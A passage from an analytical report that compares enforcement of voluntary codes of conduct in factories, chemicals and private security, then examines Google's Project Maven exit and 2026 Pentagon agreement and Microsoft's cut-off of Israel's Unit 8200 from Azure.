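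Nike also became more demanding over these years, so some grades may have fallen because the standard rose. The study also has no comparison group of uninspected factories, where conditions might have got worse. Still, the grades are hard to reconcile with the idea that inspections steadily improve factories. The grades came from Nike's own employees, who had no obvious reason to make the programme look ineffective.

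Working conditions depended on more than the code. Factories scored higher in countries with a stronger rule of law, which suggests that a private code works best where the government enforces its own rules. Locke and Romis compared two similar Nike suppliers in Mexico that had signed the same code and found that their working conditions differed greatly.

A factory that sold its whole output to Nike scored about five to nine points lower on compliance than an otherwise similar one that sold Nike almost nothing. Locke and colleagues suggest that factories with several customers may have done better because several brands were pressing them at once. Factories also scored higher when Nike's production and quality staff visited more often, even though these visitors were not there to check on labour conditions.

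Nike later encouraged its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, which reduces waste and trains workers to catch defects. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) followed more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries and compared changes at those that adopted the system with changes at those that did not. Violations of labour standards fell by 15 percentage points, mostly in wages and working hours, but health and safety did not improve. A likely explanation is that factories lose money when workers they have trained quit, which gives them a stronger reason to pay properly than to install safety features such as fire doors.

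### Campaigns over wages in Indonesia

Public pressure had a clearer effect on pay. In the 1990s, campaigners targeted textile, clothing and footwear factories in Indonesia that supplied foreign brands. The government was raising the minimum wage at the same time, so comparing wages before and after the campaigns would have overstated their effect.

Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions and industries that campaigners had targeted with wage growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. They found large real wage increases at the targeted firms. Investment and profits fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close, but they found no significant loss of jobs overall.

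An earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse 2004), estimated that the campaigns and the higher minimum wage together raised unskilled workers' real wages by 50 percent at the targeted plants. Some unskilled workers lost their jobs because of the higher minimum wage. Some of the targeted plants closed, but growth at the surviving plants made up for the closures. The campaigns probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia.

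The study measured campaigns rather than codes, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from any brand's rules. But it supports Gay Seidman's argument about South Africa, that companies do more when outsiders threaten their reputation. Wages are also easy to check, because a campaigner can ask a worker how much she earns.

### The binding agreement in Bangladesh

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories outside Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Private auditors had visited factories in the building, but audits under clothing brands' codes of conduct seldom checked whether a building was structurally sound.

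Within weeks, European brands and international trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Unlike earlier codes, it bound the brands as well as the factories. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published what they found. Brands had to stop buying from a factory that refused to make repairs, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its commitments. In January 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case.

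Some large American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign because they feared the legal liability. They formed a separate group, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which inspected factories but gave unions no such power over the brands. By 2018, 220 foreign brands had signed the Accord, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights counted nearly 250 brands in the two groups combined.

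Observers who disagree on much else agree that the buildings became safer. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) calls the gains in building safety "dramatic" and credits obligations that voluntary schemes had never placed on brands. The Clean Clothes Campaign (2018), which usually criticises the industry, wrote that factories had received credible inspections for the first time. The Accord probably worked mainly because so many brands took part. A factory that lost one customer over a locked fire exit could look for another, but a factory that lost every Accord brand at once had far fewer alternatives, and it could end the exclusion by making repairs.

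It is harder to say how much the binding terms added. Devex reports that workers were safer in factories that either group monitored, even though the Alliance didn't give unions the right to arbitration. A survey described on an LSE blog also treats the two groups together, and their factories reported better wages, working conditions and safety, and more say for workers. These factories may have differed from others to begin with, and the disaster changed many other things in Bangladesh at the same time. Arbitration may have mattered more for keeping the brands to their promises after the public lost interest.

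The best recent evidence is an experiment that the economist Laura Boudreau ran with the Alliance's brands in 84 Bangladeshi garment factories, reported in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). In a randomly chosen group of the factories, the brands enforced a national law that requires safety committees of workers and managers. Compliance and safety improved in those factories without measurable harm to productivity, and well-managed factories accounted for the gains. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than any before-and-after comparison, although the experiment tested the enforcement of one rule rather than the Accord as a whole.

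The Accord improved what its engineers inspected but little else. Anner found that union growth had stalled again by 2018. The Clean Clothes Campaign complained that the government had not raised the minimum wage since 2013, and Devex reported that workers were still afraid to speak up. Factory owners told the LSE blog's researchers that they had to pay for expensive repairs without loans or other help from the brands, which partly explains why the industry and the government opposed extending the Accord.

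The Accord has nonetheless lasted. A local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over inspections in June 2020, and the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* states that brands and unions renewed their commitments for three years from November 2023, with an automatic three-year extension. Brands and unions have also created an accord for Pakistan, so the Clean Clothes Campaign's 2018 objection that nobody had copied the model is out of date. According to the International Accord, they agreed in February 2026 to sign the Pakistan accord again.

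### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to promote human rights, labour rights and environmental protection among companies. To join, a company sends a letter in which its chief executive supports the Compact's ten principles. It must then report on its progress each year. Nobody verifies the reports, and for most of the Compact's first decade a company could go four years without filing one before the UN removed it. Georg Kell, who ran the Compact, defended the design in 2010, saying that the Compact "does not make judgments" and deliberately kept its entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others.

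Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, tested whether the learning happened. They followed 2,950 large American firms from 2000 to 2010, using investment analysts' ratings of each firm on human rights and the environment. The ratings counted strengths, such as a recycling programme or a written human rights policy, separately from concerns, such as hazardous waste or a scandal over labour in a supplier's factory. Firms can usually acquire strengths cheaply, but removing concerns is expensive. Other researchers had found that the environmental concerns tracked firms' actual pollution but the strengths did not.

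The researchers then compared changes in members' ratings after joining with changes in other firms' ratings over the same years. Members gained about one more strength and about half a concern more than non-members. The result held when they compared each member with five non-members of similar size and profit.

The researchers concluded that members used the UN's good name while avoiding the costly changes. The evidence is weaker than the sample of 2,950 firms suggests, because only 42 had joined. Companies may also join because they expect criticism. The researchers tried to rule this out by predicting membership from how many other companies in the same industry had joined, and the estimated effect on concerns became about five times as large. An effect of that size is hard to believe, and one explanation is that companies join in industries where criticism is growing for everyone. The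 safest conclusion is that joining did not improve the costly parts of members' conduct, though it is less certain whether joining made them worse.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a better test of what inspection adds, because it has run both with and without outside inspectors. Berliner and Prakash review studies of it. In its early years, when it had no outside inspectors, the programme did little to improve members' environmental performance. The industry brought in outside monitoring in 2005, and a later study found that members then began to pollute less than non-members.

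### From Nisour Square to a code for security contractors

On September 16, 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed 17 Iraqi civilians. An order from the American-led occupation authority protected contractors from Iraqi courts. A US jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in December 2020.

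The State Department acted before any code existed. Within weeks of the Nisour Square shootings in 2007, it ordered its own agents to ride with Blackwater convoys in Baghdad and had cameras fitted in the vehicles. Any later improvement in guards' behavior is therefore partly due to direct supervision by the customer.

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross were already negotiating with governments about private contractors. Their talks produced the Montreux Document, which 17 governments, including the United States, endorsed on September 17, 2008. It restates the legal duties of the states that hire contractors, the states where they work and the states where they are based, and recommends more than 70 good practices. It creates no new legal obligations and provides for no inspectors.

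The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers followed on November 9, 2010. Switzerland played a key role in both, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Private security services*. The code applies to the companies themselves. According to DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces and police, it prohibits torture and human trafficking and sets rules on the use of force. Under the code, guards may use lethal force only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that threatens life.

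The political scientist Deborah Avant examined these negotiations in *Pragmatic Networks and Transnational Governance of Private Military and Security Services* (2016) to explain why the United States, the largest buyer of these services, came to support international rules after not being keen on them at first. Avant concluded that officials, companies and campaigners changed their ideas about what they wanted as they kept working together on practical problems.

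This history offers some support for engagement, since contractors helped write standards that their biggest customer then adopted. But the standards limited the contractors, and a recent scandal had given the customer strong reason to want them. An AI company cannot count on a military being as willing to accept limits on its own conduct.

### Certification, monitoring and complaints

By 2013 about 700 companies had signed the code, and signing cost them almost nothing. That September governments, companies and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva to oversee it, with each of the three holding a third of the seats on its board. The association charges dues and checks its members, and in 2020 it had only about 100, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *10 years of the International Code of Conduct*.

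To be certified, a company must pass an audit against a recognised standard, such as the American PSC.1, and satisfy the association that it meets the code's human rights requirements. Companies that are not ready can join as transitional members or affiliates. The certificate that ICoCA (2025) gave Triple Canopy, for security work in Iraq and Kuwait until January 2028, confirms that the company's "systems and policies" meet the code's standards, but does not certify how its guards behaved. Triple Canopy belongs to Constellis, which also absorbed Blackwater's successor.

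The association monitors members through their own reports, remote tracking and site visits. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 177 companies, of which 85 were certified, working in 106 countries, territories and sea areas. In the year to October 2025 it received nine complaints against security companies, had seven active compliance concerns and expelled nobody. The low number of complaints could mean that guards behaved well, or that the people they harmed didn't know about the complaints office in Geneva. The association states that courts have convicted very few companies of complicity in abuses by their security providers, and that most victims get no justice or remedy.

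The association's budget limits how much it can check. In 2024 it had about ten employees and spent roughly 2 million Swiss francs, including 77,000 on travel. It ran a deficit, and its reserves fell by half. Governments supplied about 54 percent of its income and company dues about 39 percent. This is a better arrangement than the Sullivan system, in which signatories paid for their own grades, but the association still depends partly on the companies it judges.

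In December 2024, eleven years after its founding, the association carried out what it calls its first field-based review, at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. UN human rights experts had written about alleged abuses there and mentioned a certified company that guarded the mine. The reviewers interviewed guards, managers, police, community representatives and campaign groups, and found no credible evidence that the company had taken part in abuses. They did not investigate the Tanzanian police, who also provide security around the mine. The association sent its detailed report to the security company and Barrick, and published a summary.

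Subcontractors are another weak point. ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) list better oversight of certified companies that subcontract to smaller firms as a priority. Polaroid had the same problem with its South African distributor.

The UN's working group on mercenaries has long argued for a binding treaty because a voluntary association cannot punish crimes. The association's heaviest penalty is expulsion, which matters to a company only if its customers care about membership.

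### Governments that made membership a condition

Some customers care whether a security contractor belongs to the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA). In 2013 the State Department announced that it expected to require membership from companies bidding to guard its missions, as long as enough of the industry joined, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *State Department to Incorporate International Code of Conduct*. It did so, and a 2020 contract notice, reproduced by SAM Daily (2020), also required subcontractors that provide security services to be members in good standing. Only members may bid to protect American missions in certain areas of heightened threat, according to Benda's *Why does the United States actively support and participate in ICoCA?*. These contracts make up a large part of what the United States spends on guarding its missions.

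Switzerland's *Federal Act of 27 September 2013 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* requires the companies it covers to sign the code. According to the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), the Swiss government also tells security companies that it works only with ICoCA members, in safe countries as well as dangerous ones. The Pentagon said in 2014 only that it would treat membership as an indicator that a company complies with the code, according to ICoCA, while the State Department made membership compulsory.

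Demand from clients explains most of the association's growth. By April 2026 it had 189 companies and ten member governments, and its staff told the board that about 90 percent of demand came from clients. Contracts in Iraq and Somalia increasingly require certification. Private clients can also impose requirements, and every security company working on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline must now be a member.

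Customers can also lose interest. The United States gave the association about 201,000 Swiss francs in 2023 and 108,000 in 2024. The association did not list the United States among its sources of income for 2025, although an American official still sits on its board. If the State Department stopped requiring membership, many companies would have little reason to keep paying for audits.

These figures don't show whether guards now hurt fewer people. The association's annual monitoring summary covers complaints, compliance concerns and expulsions, but doesn't count shootings or injuries. Researchers could at least see from Nike's grades that most factories were not improving.

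### What separated the codes that worked

| Code | Who checked | What a violator risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nike's supplier code | Mostly Nike's own staff, after giving notice | Nike's orders | 22 percent of repeat grades rose and 36 percent fell |
| Bangladesh Accord | Independent engineers, who published their findings | The orders of up to 220 brands | Much safer buildings, little lasting gain for unions |
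| UN Global Compact | Nobody | Removal for not filing reports | More cheap improvements, no fewer serious problems |
| Responsible Care before outside checks | The industry itself | Very little | No clear benefit |
| Responsible Care after outside checks | Outside auditors | A failed audit | Members polluted less than non-members |
| Security contractors' code | Auditors of company policies, with few field reviews | Some government and corporate contracts | More members, effect on guards unmeasured |

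Independent inspection has the strongest evidence, because Responsible Care began to work after outsiders started checking. But inspectors find only what the customer or the state lets them see. The Accord's engineers could walk into a factory and measure its columns. An AI company that wanted an equivalent check on a military would need an inspector with a security clearance and access to records of what users asked the model to do.

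Buyer demand decides who joins a code, as it did for security contractors, and when buyers make the demand together, as in Bangladesh, the code is hard to evade. Binding terms stop those who made a promise from dropping it later, but they can also keep companies from joining, as they kept Walmart and Gap out of the Accord. Public pressure led to most of these codes and raised wages in Indonesia, but it depends on outsiders finding out what is happening.

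In each of these cases, the rules came from the side that paid. Nike could discipline a factory because it paid the factory, and the State Department can insist on a code because it hires the guards. When an AI company writes a use restriction into a military contract, the rule is supposed to restrain the paying customer. The closest equivalent to the Accord would be a joint refusal by AI developers, with outside inspectors checking that each developer kept to it.

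The security contractors' association may eventually apply its code to technology companies. Its policy work in 2025 included a recommendation to monitor technology companies that provide security services, and the association is considering revising the code. A student research group at the Geneva Graduate Institute, working with the association, recommended that the code cover drones, AI and surveillance technology. The group also recommended defining security providers to include technology companies that test warfare technology in conflict areas while giving military aid to one of the parties. An AI developer that joined on those terms would be accountable under the code for its own conduct, but its military customer would still be bound only by the law.

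## Google's exit from Project Maven and its return to military work

In 2018, after staff protests, Google gave up a Pentagon contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

### Maven and Google's part in it

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. In *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan* (2021), a podcast from the Washington think tank ITIF, Shanahan, who led Maven from the start, said analysts stared at screens for 12 hours at a time. Ten hours of a drone's 12-hour flight, he said, might show nothing but clouds or empty ground. Maven used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to alert analysts when something of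 interest appeared.

Shanahan told ITIF that Maven had four start-ups under contract within four months and Google two months later. Maven sent its first algorithm, which he called "relatively crude and brittle", to combat units within six months of starting, so Google probably contributed little to it. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, dated the contract to September 2017 and described it as a limited one for identifying objects in low-resolution drone video (Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*).

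### The staff revolt and the AI Principles

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter arguing that the company should stay out of the business of war (Tadjdeh, *Google Versus The Pentagon*). Dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). At the start of June Google told staff it would not renew the Project Maven contract.

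Google refused the protesters' request to cancel the contract. Greene wrote that Google Cloud "honors its contracts", and the work continued into 2019. Tyler Breisacher, an employee who resigned, told Business Insider that this was the best outcome for the contract itself, but that it had taken months of petitions, argument and resignations. According to Shanahan, the engineers who built the software were not the ones protesting.

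On June 7, 2018, Google published principles for its AI work, including a list of applications it would not pursue. Two clauses bear on military work. Google would not design or deploy:

- weapons, or any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

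The weapons clause depended on what counted as a product's principal purpose. Google could have argued that software for sorting drone video was an intelligence tool, and the protesters could have answered that finding targets directly facilitates injury. Google avoided deciding between these readings by leaving Maven. No outsider checked its compliance with the principles, and the company could rewrite them at any time.

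The principles also left most military business open. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. According to FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven*, Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, later said the company had been right to "press the reset button" on Maven but that the decision concerned "a discrete contract".

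### Maven without Google

Current and former Pentagon officials told Tadjdeh they feared Google's departure would have disastrous effects. Bob Work, who helped set up Maven when he was deputy secretary of defense, said he was "alarmed" and hoped it was not "a canary in the coal mine" (The Washington Times, 2018).

By November 2019 Shanahan was much calmer. He repeated the phrase about the canary, but thought it was better that the dispute had come before a war or crisis. Google had delivered "products we were very pleased with," he said, according to FedScoop.

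The Pentagon had plenty of time to replace Google. Shanahan said the partnership lasted about a year and a half, so Google kept working for more than six months after announcing that it would leave. The start-ups were already under contract, and other large cloud companies had competed for Google's share of the work, according to PBS's *Amid pressure from employees, Google drops Pentagon's Project Maven account*. Palantir later became Maven's lead contractor.

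There is little sign that Maven slowed down. Shanahan, who is proud of Maven and not a neutral witness, said that the algorithms kept improving and that users came to trust them. Within weeks of Google's announcement, the Pentagon created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI beyond intelligence work, and it put Shanahan in charge. People outside the Pentagon could easily have missed a delay of some months, but any delay did not last. By 2026, with language models added to Maven, the military could process five times as many targets a day as before, according to GZERO Media (2026).

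### Whether the Principles spread

Google's example did not become a norm because its largest rivals did not follow it. Microsoft's Brad Smith defended supplying the military a few months after Google published its principles. Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, reportedly over ethical concerns about AI, while Amazon and Microsoft continued to compete.

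Google's principles had more support among AI researchers. In 2018 the company's AI laboratory DeepMind, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign behind the pledge began before the Maven dispute, so the signatures are better evidence of a shared view among researchers than of Google's influence.

The protests affected the Pentagon, which needed engineers. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*, officials tried to soften engineers' opposition, partly by giving the new AI centre an early focus on humanitarian missions that would look good in public.

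In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted its own ethical principles, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The dispute over Maven probably made officials more eager to publish such principles, but the Pentagon had been writing rules about autonomy in weapons since 2012 and might have published the principles anyway. None of the five forbids a particular use of AI, whereas Google's weapons clause did. Shanahan concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon should have explained Maven sooner.

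### Why Google dropped the weapons clause

On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue. Google's *Responsible AI* gives three main reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, governments and international bodies had published their own standards, and there was a global competition for leadership in AI, in which "democracies should lead".

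The new version kept more of the old one than headlines suggested. Two of the four items on the 2018 list survive in some form. Google still promises to weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It entirely dropped the weapons and surveillance clauses, which were the easiest to hold the company to.

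Competition with authoritarian states is a reason to work with democratic armies, and perhaps to build weapons for them, but it doesn't explain why Google needed to drop its promise not to pursue surveillance that violates international norms. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the 2026 agreement, argues in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that even if democracies need military AI, a company can supply some uses and refuse others. According to Turner, Hassabis told staff that the principles had not changed. Turner replies that a principle is a commitment made in advance, and that a promise to weigh each case as it arises commits a company to nothing.

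### The contract of 2025 and Gemini on GenAI.mil

Five months after the change, Google won one of four Pentagon contracts, each worth up to $200 million. The government committed only about $2 million at first, according to the contract database HigherGov.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting" and to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Intercept also found that they were to run exercises forecasting the risks of future AI models.

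This is some of the best evidence that suppliers have a formal way to influence a military, since the Pentagon was paying for their advice. But a right to advise gives suppliers much less influence than a right to refuse would. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also doubts that the companies can forecast risks as well as the contracts imply.

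According to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, which grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million daily users by June 2026. In a February 2026 message to colleagues, Turner cited press reports that Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for this unclassified work and had removed some of Gemini's restrictions.

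Google still refused some military work that same month. It had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and its proposal was among those that succeeded. It withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

### The classified agreement of April 2026

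Google amended its existing Pentagon contract on April 27, 2026, to allow the use of its AI in classified military work (Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026)). The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026)).

Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the agreement names two uses that Google does not intend for its technology and that "should not" happen: mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons. The clause then adds the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers she interviewed said that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Google has no veto, and according to Charlie Bullock of the legal research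 group LawAI, it must remove Gemini's safeguards if they block a lawful use.

The wording would be weak even if it were binding. Its standard of "appropriate" human oversight resembles the one in Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons. The oversight condition may also apply to surveillance, in which case the agreement would allow mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human oversight.

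| | Principles of June 2018 | Principles of February 2025 | Classified agreement of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None whose main purpose is to injure people | No ban; Google weighs benefits against risks | "Should not" be autonomous without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific ban | "Should not" be domestic mass surveillance |
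| Who decides | Google | Google | The government, within the law |

Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, both thought Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's, though OpenAI had published only part of its contract. Google says it remains committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against these uses, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

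Google probably cannot tell whether the Pentagon respects the limits. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get access only through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. But Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside a secure military network, and that these send nothing back to Google. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deploys its AI (interview relayed in 王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

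This explains how Google could refuse the drone contest and sign the classified agreement. It knows what its own engineers are building and can stop them, but it doesn't know what an officer asks a general-purpose model to do. Polaroid had the same difficulty knowing how its film was used.

### Why protest failed the second time

Turner tried for two months to prevent the agreement. He thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but might care if a few people it could not replace did, above all Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner believes he never threatened to resign.

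Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits. Under it, a review body would advise on each contract, and Google's leaders could overrule that body only if they included the decision in a yearly report to AI staff. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but thinks Google could then have declined the contract.

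On the day Google signed the agreement, more than 560 employees published a letter urging its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse it (The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*). The letter later drew around a thousand signatures, far fewer than in 2018. Google never announced the agreement to its staff, and some employees did not know about it.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had learned from 2018 and closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network on which staff had organised. By 2026 the company could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. Refusing had also become riskier, because Hegseth's memo of January 2026 gave contractors until July 8 to accept "any lawful use" and the government had already punished Anthropic.

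Some people left anyway, but the Pentagon agreement stayed in place. A director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Dean left in August, but no public evidence links his departure to the agreement. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on electricity grids, resigned in October and said she objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Her terms of employment barred her for life from criticising Google. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force a change in the company's rules on gagging former staff.

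### A norm for seven years, or a lost seat

Supporters of the 2018 exit can argue that it set a norm that lasted nearly seven years. Google kept the weapons clause from June 2018 to February 2025, gave up a chance at the JEDI contract, and was still turning down drone work in 2026.

But Google followed the rule alone, and its principles governed what it built much better than how customers used its services. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. According to Breese, the contract barred both companies from denying service to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses, but under those terms it could not simply cut off a body that used its services for a purpose the principles excluded.

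Google lost less influence over military AI by leaving Project Maven than it may seem, because nothing suggests that the companies that stayed won limits on Maven's use. Google also regained a place among the military's AI suppliers within months of dropping the clause. Critics can still argue that the exit only reduced its influence. Palantir took the leading role in Maven, and some officials still distrusted Google eight years later. They feared the company could "bow out again", according to a March 2026 New York Times report that Turner quotes.

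Google's return is the stronger test of engagement, and so far the result is poor. Turner points out that Hassabis was in a position to influence every one of these contracts, but the classified agreement contains no binding limit. Hassabis might have prevented something worse, but Turner asks what that could have been, since the terms were already close to the worst he had imagined. Hassabis reportedly thinks a formal governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that having people with good judgment involved in the decisions is a better safeguard. That might be true of decisions inside Google, but under this agreement the government decides how the AI is used.

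Google's 2018 exit made a threat to leave believable, which in theory should have helped it bargain. But the Pentagon did not depend on Google because it already had OpenAI and xAI, and its technology chief said in an interview reported by Fortune in March 2026 that he wanted "all of them". Google's threat might have been more effective if it had negotiated together with OpenAI and Anthropic before any of them signed, which Turner thinks was possible.

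Shanahan, the officer whom Google's exit hurt most directly, now accepts that a supplier may set some limits. In February 2026 he wrote that he was more sympathetic to Anthropic's position than he had been to Google's in 2018 (Fortune (2026)). He also called it "ludicrous" to suggest putting any current language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon (Marcus, *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*). But he had retired in 2020, and the officials who negotiated with Google two months after he wrote this insisted on "any lawful" use.

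## Microsoft's partial cut-off of an Israeli military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft switched off cloud and AI services that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency, had used to store and analyse intercepted Palestinian phone calls. It went on selling to the rest of the Israeli military. Google's classified agreement gives it no way to stop the Pentagon from misusing Gemini, but Microsoft had more control over Unit 8200 because the unit kept its files on Microsoft's servers.

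### How the calls reached Microsoft's servers

In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters near Seattle. Sariel wanted to move huge amounts of secret intelligence into Azure, Microsoft's service for renting storage and computing power. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, published on August 6, 2025, reported that Nadella supported a plan to give the unit its own separate area within Azure. The newspaper investigated with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call.

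Unit 8200 built a system that let its officers record, replay and analyse the mobile phone calls of people across Gaza and the West Bank. The recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner. Leaked documents mentioned in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* put the Israeli military's data on Dutch servers at 11,500 terabytes, but it is unclear how much of that belonged to the unit.

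Israeli accounts describe the system as a defence against attacks. All Israel News wrote that the military used it to track terrorist activity and other threats. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* warned that losing it could harm national security, because officers listened for people planning attacks. Microsoft didn't dispute that purpose. It objected that its standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, a principle it says it has applied in every country for more than two decades.

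### Why Microsoft's first review found nothing

Microsoft had looked into its Israeli military business before. In February 2025 the Associated Press used internal Microsoft data to report on Azure subscriptions tied to Unit 8200, and employees complained about the company's role in the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed documents, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm to help. On May 15 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

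Microsoft admitted in the announcement that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own machines, or what happens in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies run. These are large gaps, but they don't explain why the review missed the phone calls, which were in Azure.

Microsoft's privacy commitments partly explain why it lacked information that the Guardian had. The company could see how much storage the ministry used and which services it paid for, but it would not open a customer's files. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later wrote that the Guardian had sources outside the company with information Microsoft could not get for this reason. Some of those sources came from Unit 8200.

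But Microsoft's second review followed the same privacy rule and did find evidence. It drew on the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, many of which presumably already existed in May. The investigators now knew from the Guardian's reporting which unit, country and kind of data to look for. Microsoft said the article contained "additional and precise allegations".

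Some Microsoft staff probably knew what Azure was storing. The Guardian reported that documents suggested Microsoft engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence such as audio files. Some employees in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, also appeared to know what the unit hoped to do with it. Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit planned to store.

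Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters. Their sources said the company's inquiry examined how some of these employees felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the military after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Several people who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

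Microsoft's experience is a warning for suppliers, such as OpenAI, that rely partly on their own engineers to notice misuse. The Microsoft employees closest to the customer were the least likely to report it, and employees with a foreign government's clearance may be barred from telling headquarters what a project is for. Polaroid, too, learned of its South African distributor's breach only through an insider.

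### What Microsoft switched off

On August 15, nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft announced a new inquiry by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. On September 25, while the inquiry was still under way, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services.

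Smith did not name the unit or say outright that it had broken Microsoft's terms. He wrote that the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The Guardian's sources said that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the week before that the unit had broken the company's terms.

According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company reviewed the decision with the Israeli defence ministry and invited it to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The summary doesn't record what the ministry replied. An Israeli security official described the decision as unilateral.

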